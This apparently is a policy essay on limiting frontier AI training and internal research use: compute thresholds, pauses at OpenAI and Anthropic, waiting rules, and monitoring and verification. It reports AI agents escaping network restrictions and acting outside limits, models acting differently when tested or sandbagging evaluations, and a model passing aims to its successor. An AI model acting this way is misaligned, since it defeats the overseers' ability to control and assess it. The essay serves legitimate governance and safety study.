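In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI gives similar reasons for basing limits on compute. Companies decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in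 a personal capacity.) Tests of a model's abilities reveal more about the danger, but nobody can run them until the model is at least partly trained.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, when lawmakers drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of all training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a more capable model.

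Outsiders have trouble estimating a company's compute without seeing its records. Vladimir Nesov, who commented in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic published new information in December, he considered whether the true figure was a quarter of that. A regulator that relies on compute therefore needs a legal right to inspect the records.

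### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

The table shows how the compute needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall if efficiency improved sixfold a year. The last column gives the number of chips that could train it within a year, using the same chips as in the example above.

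| Years from now | Compute for the same ability | Chips needed to finish within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 220 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 37 |

At this rate, in about 15 months developers would be able to match a model that crosses California's compute threshold today while staying below the EU's lower threshold. A cap fixed at 10^26 operations would therefore permit more capable models every year. To keep the permitted capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level each year, and would soon be policing computing clusters that many universities own.

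The table probably exaggerates how easily small developers could catch up, because many improvements help most in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer would also need to know the frontier companies' methods, which are mostly secret.

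The frontier companies do not have this difficulty. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records. Many took considerably less. backslashN points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving later training out of the count.

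California's SB 53 counts later training too, so most of the year's Claude models fall outside its definition of a frontier model, and the law does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report before deploying them. Anthropic would still have the duties of a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the law's compute threshold. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable may be above it, since Kaplan wrote only of "most" models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of the models that California's misses.

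### What the count leaves out

A regulator could account for more efficient training by regularly lowering the limit on computing operations. Changes in how companies train models are harder to deal with, because some operations now add much more to a model's ability than others.

Epoch AI's main example is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, which likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. o1 scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, though it also took longer to think about each answer. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability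 index.

Counting reinforcement learning toward the total does not solve this, because the total still counts every operation equally. Excluding it would be worse. Kaplan warns that limiting only pre-training could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment and safety risks.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, can also get around limits on training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI explains that current policies usually count only the compute used to train the student, though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. A company could train and report one very large model, then distill it into a series of strong models that each stay under the threshold. Under a cap, it could do the same with any teacher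 it had trained before the cap took effect.

Companies also use models to write training data and to grade other models' answers. Writing data accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU includes this compute when it measures how much was used in training, but the Biden order did not. Neither counts the compute used for grading, according to Epoch AI. A finished model can also become much more useful without further training when its developer connects it to tools, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

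A company that wanted to hide a run could divide it among several data centers, so that no single site looked big enough to report. The sites have to exchange updates to the weights, which is slow over long distances, but researchers have found ways to send less data. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on computers on three continents. The run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, so it is poor evidence that anyone could hide a frontier run this way. The law can apply to the total compute across all sites, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

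### Thresholds as a first filter, and rules based on spending

Epoch AI concludes that compute is becoming a steadily worse proxy for what a model can do. It still defends compute thresholds for the more modest purpose of picking out models that deserve a closer look. The most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on computing, and tests can then establish what each model can do.

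This argument defends a threshold well but a cap poorly, because tests will clear a harmless model that a threshold catches, while a cap stops the training run before any test could correct the mistake. A threshold still has to catch the right models, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that one set at 10^26 operations no longer does. Lawmakers could lower it to 10^25, as in Europe, and let an agency revise it every year.

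Another option is to regulate companies instead of models, which Epoch AI suggests as a way to avoid arguments over which kinds of compute to count. A law could, for example, cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic would be far above that threshold however little compute each model used. Auditors already check what companies spend, and a company can't lower the figure by relabelling pre-training as something else. California's $500 million revenue test already works partly this way.

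A rule based on company spending would not cover a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, or a thief who had stolen one. A regulator could also use it to decide which companies to watch but not which training runs to stop, so it suits duties on companies better than caps on training.

The AI Futures Project prefers to cap all the computing power a company uses for AI research and development. This would cover small experiments, reinforcement learning and distillation as well as the large training run, and the regulator would not have to judge whether any particular model was safe. Amodei is less enthusiastic about such a cap. His alternative, which Lifland quotes, is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.

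The research cap is easier to enforce objectively, but Amodei's rule targets the danger more directly. However, his rule depends on tests, and Claude and other models may already behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. For now, that is a fairly strong reason to prefer a limit based on counting chips. The research cap has a weakness too, because it would become less restrictive as companies learned to do more with the same computing power.

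### The two open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused.

Employees of the frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in late July 2026. The blog commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. One tally at the time, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that about 10% of Anthropic's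 employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal, thought the letter's wording was much too soft. The letter begins by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it at once. The commentary defends the vague wording because it let people with very different views of the danger sign. That is probably right, but it also means that the signatures are weak evidence of how many of these employees would support an actual pause.

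### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in late July, after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also shifted resources toward safety. On 20 September, one of its agents got around the new network restrictions during a test and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and running further adversarial tests, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

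The September pause covered inference as well as training. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, said the company had completely stopped running its most capable models. If it had halted only training, those models could have repeated the escape.

A few days later OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes this decision as separate from the training pause.

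OpenAI's first pause was evidently too short, or the company fixed too little during it, since another escape followed within two months. A pause gives people time to work on a problem, but it makes the next model safer only if they succeed.

Anthropic's delay was different because no emergency forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He called the decision proactive and denied that an incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He also called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That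 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Lifland's model of AI progress suggests a much smaller effect. In it, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas and improving their methods in the meantime, so the January run should use better methods than a November run would have. The company can also use the idle chips for reinforcement learning on models it already has, much as a release ban can free chips for research.

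A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have turned to later training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, though an embedded evaluator could. Even if the delay hardly slows progress, it may still be worthwhile for security, because the new model would be harder to steal if Anthropic had strengthened its defences before the weights existed.

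### Amodei's position

Amodei opposes pausing AI development but thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt the last point.

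Postponing one run by six weeks fits this position, because Anthropic's overall development continued. Amodei also proposes a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model. The government could block any frontier training, internal deployment or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei's waiting period for new models is a further rule (see "Limits on using new models for AI research").

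In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risk very small. The disagreement over a pause depends largely on this point. A modest slowdown gives engineers the time they need if careful engineering is enough, but a few extra weeks or months will not help much if nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system.

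### The case for an international halt

Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Getting the risk very low would therefore take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. So the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard for an international agreement. The pause is meant partly to gain time and partly to convince China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

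Carlsmith argues for something less demanding, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that safety work takes time, and that a civilisation unable to slow down will fail if the work ever needs more time than the race allows. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. If they admit that slowing down might be humanity's only way to survive in some realistic scenarios, they have no plan for those scenarios.

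An opponent can reply that attempts at restraint might cause a disaster, and that this could happen more often than restraint saves everyone. Carlsmith accepts that restraint can do net harm. His argument therefore supports having the ability to stop more strongly than it supports using that ability now. The employees who signed the July letter also asked only for the ability to stop.

### Rivals and hidden training runs

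The most common objection to limiting training is that if one company or country stopped, its rivals would carry on and could catch up. Carlsmith worries about unwisely giving up ground to authoritarian governments. The objection is weak against a delay of weeks, since the leading American companies' lead over Chinese developers is longer than that. It is very strong against a halt of several years, unless rivals stop too.

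Mowshowitz replies that the United States can slow China by other means, and supports three bills in Congress that would do so, including bills on chip security and AI export oversight. Chinese developers would also have weaker American models to copy, as the AI Futures Project has argued. These measures could lengthen the American lead, but are unlikely to extend it to the many years Lifland wants.

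An agreement with China would need a way to catch cheating. Governments can track advanced chips because few companies make them. Carlsmith points out that research into better algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent, and that every improvement lets the chips inspectors have missed do more. If a treaty capped every training run at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency still improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in a little over two and a half years.

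Kaplan's disclosure made this worry more pressing. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international deal, would make new methods public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The commenter backslashN asks whether smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to do so. Another commenter infers that hidden projects are easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

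Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If the first version of Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods found since then are about three times as efficient, a hidden project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. By the arithmetic above, that means running roughly 8,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing 8,000 chips, but a much worse chance of noticing a few hundred. International limits on training are therefore easier to enforce early, and would have to restrict research as well to last.

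Countries can also agree on a halt more easily than on when to end it. Carlsmith calls these two tasks red-lighting and green-lighting. To halt, countries only need to confirm that nobody is training a large model. To approve the next model together, their experts would have to examine it closely, and might have to share algorithms and other secrets with their rivals.

### Overhang, lost benefits and state power

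A halt to training can create an overhang, in which companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods, but nobody uses them to train a large model. If computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, then after a one-year halt a company could train a model with the equivalent of 24 times the compute of its last one. That model would probably be no stronger than the one the company would have had by then without the halt, but the whole improvement would reach society at once. Carlsmith lists this among the ways that restraint could do harm.

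A regulator could make the jump more gradual by lifting the limit in stages. Returning immediately to the old limit would still allow a jump, because better methods alone would make the first new model six times as efficient. The regulator could instead start at a sixth of the old limit and double the limit every three months, which would spread the 24-fold increase over about 14 months. The government could also limit chip purchases during the halt. Both measures require companies to obey for longer, when the pressure to resume is greatest.

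A long halt to training would also delay new medicines and other benefits, which Carlsmith counts as a real loss to people alive today. But the public would keep its existing models, and might get more use out of them if companies moved chips from research to serving customers. A release ban is worse in this respect, because it withholds a model that already exists.

Carlsmith's greatest concern is power. An international body that decided who could train advanced AI might leave development to very few groups, and a national government could misuse the same authority against companies it disliked. The secret June order against Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather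 the government made them than let each company judge its own work. A simple cap on compute has the further advantage of leaving officials less discretion than a rule about acceptable risk would.

### The dangers that remain

A limit on training prevents harms that a limit on release does not. If a company never trains the next model, nobody can steal that model's weights, no insider can misuse it, and it cannot sabotage research or shape its own successor. A training limit also lets the public catch up with the company, as long as the company keeps releasing the models it already has.

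A limit on training does nothing about models that a company has already trained. Thieves and employees can still misuse them, and open-weight copies stay in circulation. If the limit covers only pre-training, the company can make an existing model considerably more capable through reinforcement learning.

A limit on large training runs does not stop research, so researchers can apply what they learned during the limit as soon as it ends.

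## Limits on using new models for AI research

A government can let a company train a new model but limit how its staff use it. This addresses the use of unreleased models to help build their successors, which release limits still allow (see "How unreleased models speed up the building of the next ones"). Some proposals from the second half of 2026 restrict the computing power available for research. Others require a company to wait before using a new model for research, or to release the model to the public first. Waits of two weeks would probably delay the most dangerous models by only a month or so. A release-first rule does more to close the gap between companies' internal models and public ones, but it rewards companies for releasing models early.

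### Reserving computing power for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project published four options in August. The simplest is a temporary stop on making frontier models more capable, including models that only staff can use. If companies had to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, as the group suggests, auditors would only have to look for chips used for anything else. The gap between internal and public models would stop growing, and it would close if the companies released the models they had. But engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models, and a company might generate training data for later use. The group sees this measure as a stopgap until the government has better rules ready.

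For the longer term, the group suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and at least 25% on openly published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Anthropic used roughly 40–50% of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, so these shares would cut its capability research by roughly 90%, unless much of its research was already about safety. They would also prevent a company from moving spare chips to research when a release ban reduces the number of customers using its best model.

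Auditors would have about as much access as a trusted employee, and would check that computing power recorded as serving customers was used for that. A company could cheat by having an outside firm use its AI service to generate training data, then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of their customers' use.

Safety research is harder to audit because much of it also makes models more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety share, so that a company doing capability research there would be funding work its competitors could use. A company may respond by keeping its real production code out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models it uses. The group would start the share at about 5%, allow some redactions,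 and raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress.

A fixed share also becomes a looser limit over time. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, 5% of its total in about 20 months will equal half of today's total. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the shares accordingly. Companies might respond by training models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

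The group is confident that strict limits would be good once AI has fully automated software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all favour trying a moderate version now.

### Waiting before research use

As an alternative to the 70% customer share, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least about nine months earlier. Auditors would decide whether each internal model's work counted as AI research. If a company released its models within a few months of training, the public would get each one before the company's researchers could use it for AI research. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap", although the company might still have a stronger model in testing.

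The faster models improve, the more this rule slows research. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in autumn 2026, a nine-month-old model would be about 22 points behind on the company's capability index, compared with about 12 points at the older pace. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much can therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little. The rule also delays the chance for a model capable of sabotaging research to do so.

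annawang proposes a much shorter wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer files a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the auditor can check whether the model that staff are using has completed its wait. Until then, staff may only test its safety. A company that filed a fingerprint every day could always use the version from 10 days before, so the gap would shrink by at most 10 days.

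The wait before staff can use a new model for AI research may have to get longer, because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents take more time to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could let staff use one named checkpoint early, such as a repaired model that could counter a harmful one. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

Companies could try to avoid the wait by dividing a big improvement into many small ones, none large enough to trigger it. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up. A company that wrongly reported a model as exempt would face a penalty.

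As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for some AI research. According to Lotz, the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and only to research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic can decide which models advance the frontier and which research the wait covers, though its embedded evaluators could check those decisions. Amodei's proposed law, which Lifland quotes, would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it substantially.

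Fourteen days is short for thorough testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluation methods. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of them on active evaluation, about a week longer than a 14-day wait would have allowed.

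### Releasing a model before using it for research

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the fingerprints of the public model and the one researchers use. The rule would eliminate the five-point lead that Brinton measured at Anthropic for research use, though a company could still hold a better model that it was only testing. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow development enough by itself, but likes it because it is clear, costs companies little revenue and lets the United States keep its lead over China.

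When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, its researchers could keep using them, apart from the 14-day wait. Under Brinton's rule, they would have had to stop, so the pause would also have limited research.

The rule also gives companies a strong reason to release early. If a new model would greatly speed up a company's research, each day spent on safeguards delays that gain, so the company may release the model before the safeguards are ready. It could also make a token release, at a very high price or in one small country. Whether a release counts could be hard to judge. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. If releasing the heavily guarded Fable counted as releasing that model, Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos even though the public had never tried it.

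Patel would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days. A one-day release would then not be enough, and outsiders would have three months to find faults. But the company would have even more reason to rush the release, since the 90 days would start only then.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes the case for this order as taking the smaller risk before the larger one. That argument applies better to misalignment than to misuse by strangers. Patel also expects that releasing ever more advanced models may become very unpopular, and that companies may fear a strong government reaction. A company might then prefer to keep its best models private, which the rule would discourage.

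A government could reduce the danger of early release by also requiring a safety check before release. The company would then have to pass the check before using the model for any research.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January 2027, files its fingerprint the same day and releases it on 1 April.

| Rule | Research use may begin | Compared with public release | Incentive for the company |
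|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on research use | 1 January | 90 days before | Use the model at once and release it when convenient |
| 10-day wait after filing | 11 January | 80 days before | File fingerprints early and often |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15 January | 76 days before | Treat new models as minor advances |
| 60-day wait | 2 March | 30 days before | Divide large improvements into small ones |
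| 90-day wait | 1 April | Same day | The same, but stronger |
| Public release first | 1 April | Same day | Release as early as possible |
| 90 days in public first | 30 June | 90 days after | Release as early as possible |
| Nine months after training | 1 October | Six months after | Finish models sooner and get more out of old ones |

The 90-day wait and Brinton's rule give the same date here only by coincidence. If the government delayed the release until 1 July, research could still begin on 1 April under the 90-day wait, but not until 1 July under Brinton's rule or 29 September under Patel's. A fixed wait therefore slows the company's research a little, but the public still falls further and further behind during a long release ban.

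### How much time a wait buys

Research continues during a 60-day wait because staff can still use the best model already available to them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because each new model arrives later and is then subject to its own wait.

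Lifland gets similar results. A 60- to 90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland warns that these figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also relies on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both analyses draw on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

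Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Based on their 60-day result, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. This extrapolation is crude, but even if it is far off, a 14-day wait would be much too short to gain a year. Lifland still thinks Anthropic's experiment is worthwhile, partly because it lets the company practise.

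### A limit on risk, judged by outsiders

The AI Futures Project's remaining option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk a company's work would pose over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of those estimates below a maximum. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, it might have to withdraw the model to stay below the limit. Under a compute share or a waiting rule, the company could legally keep using the model. The risk limit would also reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient methods.

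The effect on the gap between internal and public models would depend on the assessors. They might make a company stop using a model internally, or they might judge release more dangerous than internal use and so widen the gap.

To illustrate a possible limit, the group supposes that a full-speed race from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. With risk limits, the United States might cut this to around 40% and stay ahead of China. For three companies, the group translates this into an average of roughly 1% a month each. If the risks are independent,

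total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)^(companies × months)

and three companies at 1% a month reach 40% in about 17 months. A slower race would last longer, so the monthly limit would have to be lower. Over 30 months it would be about 0.6%. The group admits that even 1% is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Nobody can yet measure such risks precisely enough to enforce a limit of 1%. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to seize control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on companies' alignment tests. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates. In August the AI Futures Project called this option its best guess at the ideal regime. By December, Lifland was referring readers to a newer post from the group, *Safety-case-based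 pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

### What counts as AI research

Any rule on research use needs a definition of research. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that companies have used models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. The other extreme is a model that builds its successor without human involvement. Much of the work in between is hard to classify. For example, an engineer might use a new model to speed up the software that serves customers and then find that the same change speeds up training.

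IFP, a think tank, suggests setting thresholds for specific automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. A narrow list would leave most work unrestricted, but it would make it easier for companies to avoid the limits by relabeling their work. annawang's ban on everything except safety testing is easier to check, but it blocks harmless work.

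A company could use distillation to get around a rule that covered only direct use. It could train an older, approved model on the new model's outputs and give researchers the improved version. Fingerprints would help because retraining changes the weights, so the retrained model would be a new checkpoint that has not completed a wait. An auditor would still have to compare the retrained model's capability with that of the last approved model.

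Exempting safety research is attractive because researchers need to study a new model to find its faults, and may need a strong model to monitor others. Anthropic's wait covers only capability research, so its safety researchers can use a new model immediately. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to avoid. Its proposal could instead allow safety research only within the published share of computing power.

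Safety is another reason to keep the exemption narrow. A misaligned model could do great damage if it helped design the methods for aligning its successor. Staff could reasonably test a new model from the first day, but should be slower to trust it with alignment work.

annawang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as use, even though reinforcement learning involves running the model on many tasks. If the rule also blocked the next round of training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused methods would pile up during the wait. The price of this exemption is that the model can keep improving. By the end of a 90-day wait, the company may have a much stronger version, which then needs a wait of its own. The exemption should not cover a model that writes training data or grades answers for a different model, because that is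 AI research.

### Rivals abroad

A national rule does not bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that if the United States halted, China would take roughly a year to catch up, because it would have fewer American advances to copy. On those figures, the United States could probably wait 60 days without losing its lead. The nine-month rule is riskier if China does not adopt a similar one, though the group says the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead.

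A release-first rule like Patel's would also give foreign developers 90 days to distil a new American model before its maker could use it to build a successor. Patel's wording bars a company from using a model to build "its successor". Read literally, this would let OpenAI do research with a new Anthropic model before Anthropic's own researchers could.

An international waiting rule would be hard to verify. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and checking compliance through means such as inspectors and satellites. A waiting rule would be harder to verify than a shutdown, because inspectors would have to know which model was running and what work it was doing.

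### How OpenAI restored access to a paused model

OpenAI's handling of one internal model shows why a company should set the conditions for resuming use before pausing access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model acted outside its restrictions. Existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused internal access.

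OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can pause it. The company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that there had been no serious circumvention since.

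These were sensible steps, but outsiders cannot judge whether the result was good enough. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards had to catch, or who judged how severe those actions were. A company that chooses its standard after seeing the results can choose one it has already met, and researchers who want their best tool back have an incentive to accept it.

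The number of trials matters a lot. If safeguards catch every serious failure in *n* independent trials, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 14% for 20 trials and 1% for 300. OpenAI had also designed its safeguards after studying failures of this kind, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. A condition set beforehand could fix the number of trials and the highest acceptable miss rate, require some situations that the engineers had never seen, and name an outside judge.

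*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper, proposed a similar idea. A developer would pause certain work whenever a model failed a set of evaluations. Other developers would pause related work, and all of them would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The main difficulty is putting numbers on those thresholds before a company has a model it wants to use.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a waiting period limited to safety testing can leave failures undiscovered, because its staff found the failures through real use after the tests had missed them. annawang's rule would forbid such use during the wait. Amodei's would allow it if the work did not improve future models, so a small group could try the model on low-stakes tasks under close monitoring.

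OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the next day. The breach happened in a test with the deployment safeguards off, so it is not evidence that the new monitor failed. A standard for resuming use should still cover such tests.
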